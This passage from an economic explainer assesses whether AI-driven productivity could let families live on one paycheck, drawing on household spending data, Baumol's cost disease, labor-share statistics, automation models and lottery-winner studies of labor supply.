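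The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also tries to prevent a general fall in prices. It aims for inflation of 2% a year, so if AI pulled inflation below that, the Fed would probably cut interest rates to encourage spending. Televisions and legal advice could still get cheaper while rents and haircuts rose enough to keep overall inflation near 2%. Families would then benefit from AI mainly if their pay rose faster than prices.

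### What families buy

How much a family gains from cheaper goods depends on how much of them it buys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) gives average spending for all American households.

| Category | Average spending, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $27,790 | 33.9% |
| Transportation | $13,492 | 16.5% |
| Food | $10,633 | 13.0% |
| Pensions, Social Security and personal insurance | $10,175 | 12.4% |
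| Health care | $6,470 | 7.9% |
| Entertainment | $4,084 | 5.0% |
| Clothing | $2,010 | 2.5% |
| Education | $1,583 | 1.9% |
| Everything else | $5,667 | 6.9% |

These averages include retired people and people who live alone. Families with children spend more on most things. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* series, married couples whose oldest child was between 6 and 17 spent $21,066 on shelter (housing without utilities, furniture and the like) in 2024, about 29% more than the average household. The bureau put such couples' health care spending at $7,712 in 2023.

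Bezos also said food would get cheaper, but groceries make up only about 8% of the average household's spending. If AI halved grocery prices, the household would spend about 4% less overall. Shelter and health care together make up 29% of spending. If neither got cheaper, the price of everything else would have to fall by more than 40% to bring average prices down by 30%.

The things that have become cheap are mostly small items in a family's budget. The government's consumer price index rose by about 87% between 2000 and 2025. Housing costs roughly doubled, childcare more than doubled, college tuition nearly tripled and hospital care more than tripled. Clothes cost about what they did in 2000. The measured price of televisions fell by more than 90%, partly because statisticians count a bigger, sharper screen as a price cut.

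*Squeezing the Budget* (Javaid and Sun, 2026), a report for the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, examines how this affected working-age households. Among the middle third by income, real income rose by 9.1% between 2004 and 2024, while spending on housing, transportation, groceries, health care and childcare rose by 9.9%. These essentials took about 52% of income in both years, so after twenty years of technical progress, a typical middle-income family had about the same share of its income left over. For the lowest third, the share spent on essentials rose from 87.5% to 95%, while for the highest third it fell from about 40% to 36%. The survey does not separate prices from quantities, so some of the extra spending may have bought more or better things.

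### The cost disease

The American economist William Baumol gave the best-known explanation of why some prices keep rising while others fall. In the 1960s he pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease.

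Imagine a town with a chair factory and a daycare center:

1. A factory worker makes ten chairs an hour and earns $20, so the labor in each chair costs $2. A daycare worker also earns $20 an hour and looks after four children, so an hour of care costs $5 per child.
2. New machines let the factory worker make twenty chairs an hour, and competition for staff pushes factory pay up to $40. The labor in each chair still costs $2.
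3. The daycare center has to pay about $40 too, or its staff will leave for the factory. Each worker still looks after four children, so an hour of care now costs $10 per child.

Daycare workers are no less efficient than before, but the service costs more. People whose pay has doubled can afford it as easily as they used to, because an hour's pay still buys four hours of care. The higher price is a serious problem for anyone whose pay has not doubled.

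Cost disease also reduces how much households gain from the machines. If a household spends half its money on chairs and half on care, its pay has doubled but its cost of living has risen by half, so its real pay is up by only a third. The couple in the earlier example needed a 43% rise in real pay, so even doubling factory productivity would not let them live on one paycheck at their old standard of living.

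Car repair has some of the same features. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that average spending on vehicle insurance rose 11.5% in 2023 and 12.3% in 2024, partly because repairs became more expensive. It links the higher repair costs to more advanced parts and a shortage of mechanics.

Baumol's argument applies to work that takes as many hours as it always has. It doesn't fully explain the rising price of housing, a family's largest expense, because that price also depends on land.

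### Housing

Bezos told CNBC that rents are high because government subsidizes demand through the tax system and holds back supply through zoning and permitting. Javaid and Sun, who want higher taxes on the wealthy, agree with him about zoning. They also blame construction and electricity costs, corporate landlords, and private equity firms that buy up homes.

If zoning is a main cause of high housing costs, AI can do little about it directly. Software that processes permits faster would still have to reject an apartment building where the law allows only detached houses. Faster approvals would help legal projects, since builders often pay interest on land and loans while they wait. But residents and local officials decide what is legal, and many homeowners like the current rules.

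Robots and better design software could cut construction costs. Suppose a house sells for $500,000, with $200,000 of that for the land and $300,000 for the building. If AI cuts building costs by a third, the house costs $100,000 less to produce. Where builders can easily get more land, competition will bring the price down to about $400,000. But if they can't, buyers will still bid $500,000 for the few houses available, and the landowner can charge $300,000 for the plot. Cheaper construction therefore helps families most in places that let builders add more homes.

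Technology can also make more land useful. If self-driving cars let parents work or sleep on a long commute, families could live farther out, where land is cheaper. Remote work has a similar effect. Either might lower house prices more than robot bricklayers would, though families would still compete for places at sought-after schools.

A family's housing bill also depends on interest rates, which construction technology does not control. The median sale price of a house fell 0.9% over the year to the end of 2024, but average spending on owned homes rose 7% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cited high mortgage rates and a small supply of homes for sale. In 2025, average spending on shelter rose 8%, while overall consumer prices rose 2.6%.

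### Bidding against two paychecks

The bidding for houses behind the two-income trap could continue if AI raised everyone's pay. If a bank lends three times a couple's income, a couple earning $70,000 and $50,000 can borrow $360,000, but only $210,000 if they have just the first paycheck. If AI raised all pay by 43%, the first paycheck would grow to about $100,000, and a couple living on it could borrow $300,000, while a couple with both paychecks could borrow about $514,000.

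The outcome depends on how many couples live on one paycheck. In the earlier example, a hundred families want fifty houses near a good school. If every couple has these incomes and sixty keep two jobs, those sixty bid the price up to about $514,000, and no one-paycheck couple gets a house. If only forty keep two jobs, ten houses are left for the others, and sellers have to accept about $300,000. Real couples differ in income and savings, so prices would change more gradually. But the first couples to give up a paycheck would be at the greatest disadvantage, which could discourage many who would happily do it if everyone else did too.

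Families that already live on one paycheck spend about the same share of their budget on housing as all households do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, households of two or more people with one earner spent $79,360 in 2024, of which $26,953, or 34%, went to housing.

More building would weaken this competition. If higher pay led developers to build fifty more houses near the school, or the town opened a second good school, a couple could go back to one job and still afford a home near a good school. Zoning therefore determines both whether buyers benefit from cheaper construction and whether other people's second paychecks push up the price.

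### Childcare

Childcare is the expense that most directly affects whether a second job is worth having. *As childcare costs skyrocket, states need a new approach*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Brookings, estimates that one child adds $20,200 a year to an average married couple's spending on necessities, and that childcare accounts for half of the increase.

Estimates of the price of childcare vary widely. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, puts the national average at $13,128 for 2024, more than tuition at a public college in most states. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $28,190 for an infant and a four-year-old together. *Child Care Challenges and Adaptations* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that only 23.9% of households with children aged 13 or under paid for care in 2024, and that these households spent an average of $10,520, or 5.6% of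 their income. The higher figures are prices for regular care, while the Census figure is what households actually paid, including those with older children, who may need only a few hours after school. A couple with two small children and two full-time jobs would probably pay closer to the higher figures.

Most of the cost of childcare is staff pay. States limit how many children one adult may look after, and a common limit for infants is four. If a caregiver costs $40,000 a year in pay and benefits, each infant's share is $10,000 before the center pays for rent, food or insurance. If the full price is $14,000 and AI cuts $1,000 from the cost of billing, scheduling and record-keeping, the price falls by about 7%. Halving the staff cost per infant would require each caregiver to look after eight infants. Regulators would have to be convinced that cameras or robots made that safe, and many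 parents would refuse anyway.

Cutting profits would not make childcare much cheaper either. According to Brookings, most providers have margins below 1%, even though their employees are among the lowest-paid in the country. There is also no surplus of places to push prices down. Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care Prices Rival Major Household Expenses* (2026) reports that supply failed to keep pace with families' needs in 2025.

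If AI did make childcare much cheaper, more couples would probably have two earners, the opposite of what Bezos forecasts. Brookings estimates that capping what families pay, on a scale that rises with income, would let another 1.3 million parents of young children join the labor force. That estimate comes from a model of subsidies, but parents deciding whether to take a job would weigh the same costs and benefits if the price fell for another reason. Expensive care pushes some parents out of work. In a survey by the parenting site BabyCenter, cited by Brookings, 13% of mothers had left the labor force because of rising costs, and another 45% were thinking about quitting or cutting their hours.

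### Health care and college

AI could do more in health care, where much of the work is mental or clerical, such as reading scans, writing notes, coding bills and arguing with insurers over claims. A clinic that needs half as many billing staff could charge less. AI could also help patients decide whether they need to see a doctor and shorten the search for new drugs.

Nurses still have to turn patients in bed, and surgeons still have to operate. The cost disease continues in those jobs until robots can do them. The law also reserves many decisions for licensed professionals. If an AI system can choose the right prescription but only a doctor may sign it, the patient still pays for the doctor's time, though perhaps for less of it.

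Even if AI cuts the cost of providing health care, the savings might not reach families. Insurance premiums make up two-thirds of what the average household spends on health care, not counting the part employers pay. A hospital with no local competitor can cut its costs and keep its prices the same. Javaid and Sun list mergers among insurers and among hospitals as one cause of rising costs, and newer, more expensive technology as another. New treatments often add to spending because they let doctors treat people they could not help before, and AI could do the same. A family might then get much better care for the same premium, but that would not free up money to replace a paycheck.

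College is a smaller expense in an average year. Married couples with children spent an average of $3,213 on education in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the cost falls heavily on the few years when a child is enrolled. An AI tutor can give a student individual help at any hour for far less than a human tutor costs. But students also pay for a degree that employers recognize, and for classmates, laboratories and a place to live. Students can get federal aid only at accredited colleges, which makes it hard for a cheap new college to compete. The most selective colleges add few places, so parents with more money may bid for those places much as they bid for houses near good schools.

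### Could AI cure the cost disease?

In Baumol's account, machines raised productivity in factories much more than in services. AI can raise productivity in services too. If a lawyer with AI can advise five clients in the time one used to take, legal advice can get cheaper even as lawyers' pay rises. Cost disease would then affect fewer services than in the past, chiefly those that need manual work, a physical presence or a person the customer trusts. However, childcare and nursing are among them, and they would take up a growing share of family spending as other things got cheaper.

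The labor shortage Bezos predicts would make this worse. Daycare centers, hospitals and builders would have to raise pay to keep their workers, and daycare centers, with margins below 1%, would have to pass nearly all of the increase on to parents. The mass layoffs Amodei has warned about would have the opposite effect. Former office workers would look for jobs in care and construction, which would hold down pay and prices there, though licensing would keep many of them out of nursing for years.

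Bezos could be right about both a labor shortage and cheap services if robots did much of the hands-on work and people's wants grew even faster than the robots' output. Without such robots, a shortage of workers makes care and construction more expensive. But the robots would also reduce the need for workers in the jobs that screen-based AI cannot do, which makes a shortage harder to explain.

AI is currently making some things more expensive. Data centers need huge quantities of memory chips, and that demand has raised the cost of chips for phones and laptops, devices that families had come to expect to get cheaper or better every year. Gizmodo objected to Bezos's forecast by citing rising prices on Amazon, but those are a weaker example because he gave no date for his prediction.

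Data centers also compete with households for electricity, and in some regions ordinary customers help pay for the power plants and lines that serve data centers. The average household spent 4.1% more on utilities and fuels in 2025. That increase was larger than overall inflation, but it also reflects the weather, fuel prices and how much power each family used. The shortages of chips and electricity should ease once manufacturers and utilities build enough new chip factories and power plants, which will take years.

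## Would the gains from AI reach paychecks?

The waiting times calculated earlier depend on pay growing as fast as output per hour. That happens only if wages and benefits remain the same share of what the economy produces. Economists call this the labor share. The rest goes to profits, interest, rent, taxes and the replacement of worn-out equipment.

Average pay per hour = labor share × output per hour

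If an hour of work produces $100 of goods and services and the labor share is 50%, average pay is $50 an hour. Suppose AI raises output to $120 an hour while the labor share slips to 45%. Productivity then rises by 20%, but average pay rises by only 8%, to $54. If the share dropped below about 42%, average pay would fall below the original $50.

In the earlier example, productivity had to rise by 43% before one paycheck could replace the couple's two. If the labor share fell from 50% to 45% during that time, productivity would have to rise by 59%. At 2% a year, that would take about 23 years instead of 18.

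The formula is true by definition, so it is not a forecast by itself. But anyone who forecasts higher pay from higher productivity is also forecasting the labor share. Bezos has said little about that, beyond his assurance in June that the rewards would be shared.

### Where the labor share stands

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the United States, in the third quarter of 2026. If workers receive less than half for the full year, it will be the first time since 1929, when the official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), begins at 49.5%. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course for this, but calls it the first such year on record. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970. The revised edition,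 the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), puts the 2025 share at 50.9%.

The year 1970 is a better comparison than 1929, because the series leaves out what people earned from their own farms and shops, and far more Americans ran them in 1929. If employees received the same share of income today as in 1970, their average pay would be about 18% higher.

Pay can rise even when labor's share of income falls. The economy's total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Real hourly pay also rose over the past year, but only about half as fast as productivity.

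Another official measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the labor share slightly higher, at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That measure leaves out farms, government and nonprofits, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. This is hard to estimate because, as *Three Measures of Labor's Share* (Mullin 2019) points out, business owners typically put in both hours and money. If a bookshop owner makes $80,000, some of that is pay for working in the shop and some is a return on the money invested in it. The bureau assumes that owners' hours are worth what employees in the same sector earn, and treats anything above that as income from capital.

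In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York object to how journalists read both measures. Both are economists at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on business. They note that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents goes to corporate income tax and taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs. Nobody takes that money home, so they exclude it. Of what is left, employees get 68.3%, owners of capital get 22.6%, and people who run their own businesses get 9.1%.

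| Measure of the labor share | Latest figure (2026) | Earlier high |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% | 58.4% (1970) |
| Pay in nonfarm businesses, including the self-employed | 53.0% | 66.2% (late 1960) |
| Employee pay as a share of income after depreciation and taxes | 68.3% | about 75% (1970s) |

Employees receive about 69% of all income today, as they did in the late 1940s, so DiSalvo and York describe their measure as having made a round trip. But the share going to the self-employed has halved from 18% over that period, and DiSalvo and York think most of that income is pay for work. If all of it counts as labor income, the labor share has fallen from about 87% to 77%. They are right that owners receive far less than half of all income, but on their figures owners' share has risen from 13% to 22.6%.

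The cost of replacing worn-out equipment will matter more as AI spreads. The chips in data centers go out of date within a few years, and a company that has to keep replacing them needs more revenue to cover that expense. Part of any further fall in the gross labor share would therefore pay for new chips rather than go to shareholders.

Tax changes have also made labor's share of income look smaller than it is. They gave many doctors, lawyers and other professionals who own their firms a reason to take their earnings as profit instead of wages. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, on the blog econjared, Jared Bernstein, an economist who advised President Biden, cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the labor share's decline to this relabeling.

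AI cannot explain most of the decline either. The share had already fallen to 51.7% by 2022, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) described the 2022 level as the lowest since the Great Depression. AI may have contributed to the two-percentage-point drop since then, but so may tariffs, which count as non-labor income, and a burst of inflation in 2026 that outpaced wages.

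The recent figures also weaken part of Bezos's argument. The labor shortage he expects should push up pay and, with it, the labor share. Bernstein notes that before 2000 the share tended to rise when unemployment was low, but that it has lately fallen despite low unemployment. In 2021 and 2022, employers had more trouble hiring than at any time in decades. Wages rose quickly, but prices and profits rose faster, and the share was lower in 2022 than in 2019. A labor shortage may help workers but not be enough to keep pay in line with productivity.

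### The dispute over pay and productivity since the 1970s

EPI and the Heritage Foundation disagree about whether pay has kept up with productivity largely because they count different workers, and partly because they use different price indexes.

Average pay can rise while most people's pay stays the same. Suppose nine workers earn $20 an hour and a tenth worker earns $120, which makes the average $30. If the tenth worker's pay doubles, the average rises by 40%, to $42, but the median, the pay of the worker in the middle, is still $20. If output also rises by 40%, the labor share doesn't change. A stable labor share therefore doesn't guarantee that a typical family's pay will rise with output, which is why Bernstein recommends looking at median pay.

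The price index matters because workers do not buy the same things that they make. Statisticians adjust output for the prices of everything American businesses produce, including machinery and software that no family buys. They usually adjust pay for the prices of what consumers buy, in which rent and gasoline weigh heavily. If software gets cheaper and rent does not, an hour's output grows faster than what an hour's pay will buy, even with a constant labor share. The formula then needs a third term:

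Real pay per hour = labor share × output per hour × (output prices ÷ consumer prices)

Figures published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2026 show the effect. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses rose by 20.2%, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose by 9.5%. Adjusted for output prices instead, pay rose by about 12.6%. So about three points of the gap come from the choice of price index, and almost eight come from the fall in the labor share. These averages don't reflect widening differences between workers.

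Economists who find little or no long-run gap between pay and output usually look at average pay and adjust both pay and output for the same prices. This fairly tests whether employers as a group have passed on what their workers produce. But a family considering life on one paycheck is concerned with what typical pay will buy, including housing, and by that measure pay has clearly lagged behind output.

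Pay can lag behind productivity for decades and still respond to it. *Productivity and Pay* (2018), by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, compared periods of faster and slower productivity growth between 1973 and 2016. When productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster, and the pay of workers who were not managers grew 0.4 to 0.7 points faster. This suggests that other forces held typical pay down, and that it would have grown even more slowly if productivity had stagnated.

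That is somewhat encouraging for Bezos's prediction. If AI added one percentage point to the 2% yearly growth assumed earlier and workers received only 0.4 to 0.7 of that point, the example couple would wait 13 to 15 years, instead of the 12 years if workers received all of it. However, the estimate comes from a period when new technology mostly left people plenty of tasks that machines could not do.

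### How automation raises or lowers pay

Daron Acemoglu, whose low forecast of AI's effect on output appeared earlier, developed the most widely used model of automation and pay with Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains the model for a general audience of economists. In it, producing anything requires a range of tasks, and employers assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

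Consider an insurance company whose staff read claims, talk to customers and settle disputes:

1. AI becomes cheaper than people at reading claims, so the company hands it that task. The claims readers lose their work, which economists call displacement. The labor share falls, because some of the money that used to pay them now pays for software and computers.
2. The company's costs fall, and competition makes it charge less. Customers buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, such as restaurant meals. Employers then need more people for the tasks that AI cannot do, whether those are settling disputes or cooking.
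3. The company may create tasks that did not exist before, such as auditing the AI's decisions. If people do them, demand for labor rises and so does the labor share.

Average pay rises if cheaper production and new tasks add more to the demand for workers than automation takes away by replacing them, so it matters how much the technology cuts costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technologies if they are just cheap enough to replace people but hardly reduce costs, and they give self-checkout as an example. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but groceries cost about the same, so customers have little extra money to spend on what other workers produce.

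In a simple version of the model, suppose people do half of all tasks and customers spend the same amount on each task. AI then takes over a tenth of the tasks people do, and no new tasks replace them. The labor share falls from 50% to 45%. At first, the economy has only its existing machines. Later, high returns lead investors to build more, until returns fall back to normal.

| Cost of AI compared with the workers it replaces | Change in output per hour | Change in average pay |
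|---|---|---|
| 10% cheaper, at first | almost none | −10% |
| 10% cheaper, after investment | +12% | +1% |
| 90% cheaper, at first | +12% | almost none |
| 90% cheaper, after investment | +44% | +29% |

Workers do better when the AI that replaces them is very good. They also do better once investment has caught up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But even in the best case in the table, pay rises by much less than productivity. Output per hour grows by slightly more than 43%, the raise the example couple need, but the first earner's pay rises from $70,000 to only about $90,000, which is $10,000 short of what they need.

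These are averages for a single kind of worker, and actual losses would fall mostly on people like the claims readers. In *Tasks, Automation, and U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in American wage differences over four decades to the falling relative pay of groups who did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

New tasks for workers could close the gap between pay and productivity, as they did in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks increased it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%.

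Bezos's comparison of AI to a bulldozer fits the case in which a worker keeps the job and gets a better tool, since a bulldozer still needs a driver. In the model's terms, his claim that people have endless things they want done is a forecast of many new tasks. But AI may learn the new tasks as fast as businesses think of them. If software can both make and audit insurance decisions, the auditing job will not go to a former claims reader.

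### If AI replaces most workers

In the table above, investment eventually raises pay because people still do 45% of the tasks, and adding machines makes human work relatively scarce. Investment would no longer raise pay this way if machines could do every task. An employer who can get an hour's worth of accounting from a computer for $3 will not pay an accountant $40 for the same work, and each new data center adds to the computing power that competes with workers.

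*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models several scenarios in which wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If there is always some harder task that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse. They can also fall well before then if businesses automate work faster than investors build the machines that would make the remaining workers more productive.

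If wages did collapse, nearly all income would go to the owners of computers, robots and land. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality would then keep growing, because people who start with more wealth can save and reinvest more of their income. Someone without savings can earn a living today and put some money aside, but full automation would leave that person unable to earn money by working.

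Restrepo's later paper, *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), is less bleak about pay, though not about the labor share. He concludes that once AI can do all valuable work, the labor share heads toward zero, while a worker's pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Pay can still rise if the economy grows enough. For example, if output per hour grew a hundredfold and the labor share fell from 50% to 1%, average pay would double. But the doubled wage might not buy a better life if data centers and their owners bid up the price of land, energy and other things that machines cannot easily make more of.

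Competition usually forces companies to pass on their savings, which is the best argument against the prediction that owners will take nearly all the gains. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their inventions between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. This supports Bezos's point about past inventions better than his own examples did. But those consumers had jobs, and lower prices are little help to a family with no income.

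In a speech at Yale on November 12, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr treated competition as the deciding factor in who gains from AI. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said that AI could become a cheap commodity, much as the internet did, and help small businesses thrive, or that a handful of winning companies could take most of the gains and push workers' share of income down further. He did not predict either result.

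So far, returns have favored owners. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that nonfinancial companies' rate of return on capital rose after the pandemic and is high by historical standards. If competition were working as Nordhaus's figures suggest, new rivals should be bringing those returns down. That may still happen, because new companies and data centers take years to build.

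People may also still want humans to do some work that machines could do. Parents may insist on human caregivers, and patients on human nurses. The cost disease would then protect the labor share, because a growing part of family budgets would go to paying human workers.

A complete collapse of wages would require capable robots as well as capable software, so it is not the most likely outcome for the next decade. A continued slide in the labor share is much easier to imagine, because the slide began long before AI and would not need any further breakthrough to continue.

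### Families with and without shares

How a falling labor share affects a family depends on what the family owns. Consider two couples, each with one partner earning $70,000 and the other $50,000. Each couple would need $100,000 to keep its standard of living on one paycheck. The first couple owns no shares. The second has $500,000 in shares that bring in $20,000 a year, which it has been reinvesting but could spend. The table assumes that the $70,000 earner in each couple keeps a job and that income from shares grows at the same rate as total non-labor income.

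| Outcome | Output per hour | Labor share | First paycheck alone | First paycheck plus income from shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers keep their share | +43% | 50% | $100,000 | $129,000 |
| Owners gain more than workers | +43% | 40% | $80,000 | $114,000 |
| AI replaces most work | +100% | 20% | $56,000 | $120,000 |

If the labor share holds steady, both couples can give up a paycheck. If it falls to 40%, only the couple with stock can, although the average worker is still better off than before. In the last case, the couple without stock would earn $96,000 if both partners still had jobs, down from $120,000 today, even though the economy would produce twice as much per hour. The couple with stock could live on one paycheck more easily than it can now, but would depend on the stock market for over half its income.

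The table somewhat overstates existing shareholders' gains, because part of the extra income would go to replacing equipment and to people who finance new data centers. Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so someone who buys AI stocks today gains only if profits exceed those expectations.

Few families resemble the second couple. Bernstein writes that the bottom half of Americans hold no stocks. That is a slight exaggeration, since the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of families owned some, mostly through retirement accounts. But the amounts are often small. If a family had $10,000 in such an account, earning the same 4% return, its yearly income from shares would rise from $400 to $1,280 in the last case, while its first paycheck would shrink by $14,000.

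## Do people work less when they can afford to?

People have tended to work less as they grew richer, but the change has been slow, and in the United States the average workweek has hardly shortened since about 1970. A raise encourages people to work less because they are richer (the income effect), but also to work more because each hour pays more (the substitution effect).

The couple in the earlier example earn $70,000 and $50,000. The second job costs them $20,000 a year, so it adds $30,000 to what they can spend. The last row of the table assumes that these costs rise along with pay.

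| Situation | First paycheck alone | Second job adds | Increase from the second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $70,000 | $30,000 | 43% |
| Only the first earner gets a 43% raise | $100,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| Both partners get a 43% raise | $100,000 | $43,000 | 43% |

If only the first earner gets a raise, the second earner's choice is changed only by the income effect. Stopping work still costs the family $30,000, but a family with $100,000 from the first paycheck misses that money less than a family with $70,000. If both partners get the raise, the first paycheck is also $100,000, but stopping work costs the family $43,000.

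Whether the second earner stops depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in income adds the same satisfaction at any level of income. The satisfaction that the second job brings is then:

Value of the second job = ln(income with the second job ÷ income without it)

That comes to 0.36 today, 0.26 if only the first earner gets a raise, and 0.36 again if both do. A second earner who values being at home at 0.30 on the same scale works today, would stop if only the first earner got a raise, and would keep working if both did.

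Bezos predicts higher productivity across the whole economy, so the last row fits his prediction better than the one above it. Even a hairdresser whose work AI does not affect would probably get a raise, for the same reason that daycare workers do in the cost disease. Such a general raise would lead second earners to stop working only if extra money loses its appeal faster than the logarithm implies. The history of working hours gives some idea of whether it does.

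### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought people might then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected "technological unemployment" first, because employers were learning to save labor faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary.

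Keynes's forecast was about right for output but wrong for working hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculated that American output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then stopped falling. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. By then, with 17 years left in the forecast, Americans had cut their hours by only about a quarter as much as Keynes expected.

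Friedman, a Harvard economist, mainly blames inequality for the fact that working hours stopped falling in the 1970s. The median family's income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. Most families never became as rich as the growth in average output implied, so they had less reason to cut their hours. He also considered whether people kept working because work had become more pleasant as they left farming, which employed nearly half of American workers in 1870 and employs about 1% now. But most of that shift came before the 1970s, so it cannot easily explain why hours stopped falling then.

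The timing supports Friedman, and under his explanation Bezos could be right if AI raises ordinary workers' pay. But Friedman's figures are for individual workers, not couples. In the decades when typical pay grew fastest and the workweek was still shrinking, married women were moving into paid work, so more couples had two earners.

Keynes also saw a reason people might never feel rich enough to stop working. He separated needs people feel whatever their neighbors have from needs they satisfy only by getting ahead of their neighbors, and he thought the second kind might have no limit. A house near a sought-after school partly fits the second kind, because raising everyone's pay does not create more such houses.

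### Hours over time and between countries

The American experience since World War II is unusual. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) found that across countries and over the long run, hours worked fall by a little under 0.5% a year. In an earlier version, they put the total decline at about half over 150 years. They explain the decline with an income effect that slightly outweighs the substitution effect. In the example above, this means that extra money loses its appeal slightly faster than the logarithm implies.

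At that pace, working hours would fall by about 8% in the 18 years the example couple would need to get a 43% raise. A couple with two 40-hour jobs would together work about six and a half fewer hours a week. If the whole reduction came from people giving up full-time jobs, about one such couple in six would switch to a single earner. Moving everyone to a three-day week, a 40% cut, would take about 110 years. If AI doubled pay growth and people responded as they have in the past, it would still take more than 50 years.

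Comparisons between countries also suggest that people work less when they can afford to. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018) found that adults in poor countries work substantially more hours than adults in rich ones, among both men and women and at every age and level of education. In rich countries, a smaller share of adults work, and workers have shorter hours. Taxes could have caused this, since rich countries tax pay more heavily. But in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same three economists and a coauthor concluded from a model that the income effect (people wanting more free time as their incomes rise) matters more.

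Within most countries, people with higher hourly pay work fewer hours, but Bick and colleagues found that in the richest countries, hours stay flat or increase with pay. This does not fit well with Friedman's explanation. If Americans kept working long hours because their incomes grew too slowly, the best-paid, whose incomes grew quickly, should have cut back. The comparison does not prove that a raise would make any one person work more, because ambitious people may both earn more and work longer. But it gives little reason to expect well-paid professionals to take up the three-day week first.

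A job is also hard to divide. Someone who works half the week still has to commute, keep up with the work and fit in with colleagues. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart therefore argued in *Labor Supply in the Future* (2017) that as hours fall, a smaller share of people should eventually work, rather than everyone working a little less. This supports Bezos's idea that one partner would leave work, though older workers could also leave by retiring early.

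### What lottery winners do

Many things change as a country gets richer, so economists study lottery winners to see the income effect almost on its own. Luck decides who wins, and the prize does not change what an hour of work pays.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings only modestly. The researchers matched records from three lotteries to official data on about 200,000 players aged 21 to 64. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, such as subscribers with the same number of tickets in the same draw. For every $100 won, winners earned about $1.10 less a year, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of about $140,000 reduced yearly earnings by roughly $1,500, or 5.5% of the average, mostly because winners worked fewer hours.

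Americans responded about twice as strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to compare people who won state lotteries between 1999 and 2016 with people who won later. For every $100 won, household earnings fell by $2.30 a year. The economists also spread each prize over the winner's remaining years, like a yearly income. Each extra dollar of that income reduced household earnings by 52 cents. The reduction was 31 cents in the lowest-income quarter of households and 67 cents in the highest.

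Higher-income winners gave up more pay, but lower-income winners were more likely to stop working. Each $100,000 won lowered the chance of having a job by about 5 percentage points in the lowest-income quarter and 2 points in the highest. Better-paid people may have had more freedom to cut their hours without quitting, or more reason to continue their careers.

In both countries, winners' earnings fell more than their spouses' did. For every $100 won in Sweden, married winners earned 98 cents less a year and their spouses 52 cents less. In the United States, spouses' earnings fell about a third as much as winners'. This matters for Bezos's forecast, in which one partner's higher pay lets the other stop working. If couples treated all money as shared, it should make no difference who won. Golosov and colleagues caution that American winners differed from their spouses in other ways, but the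 Swedish evidence is stronger because Cesarini and colleagues could check which partner owned the ticket or account in two of the lotteries.

### A thousand dollars a month

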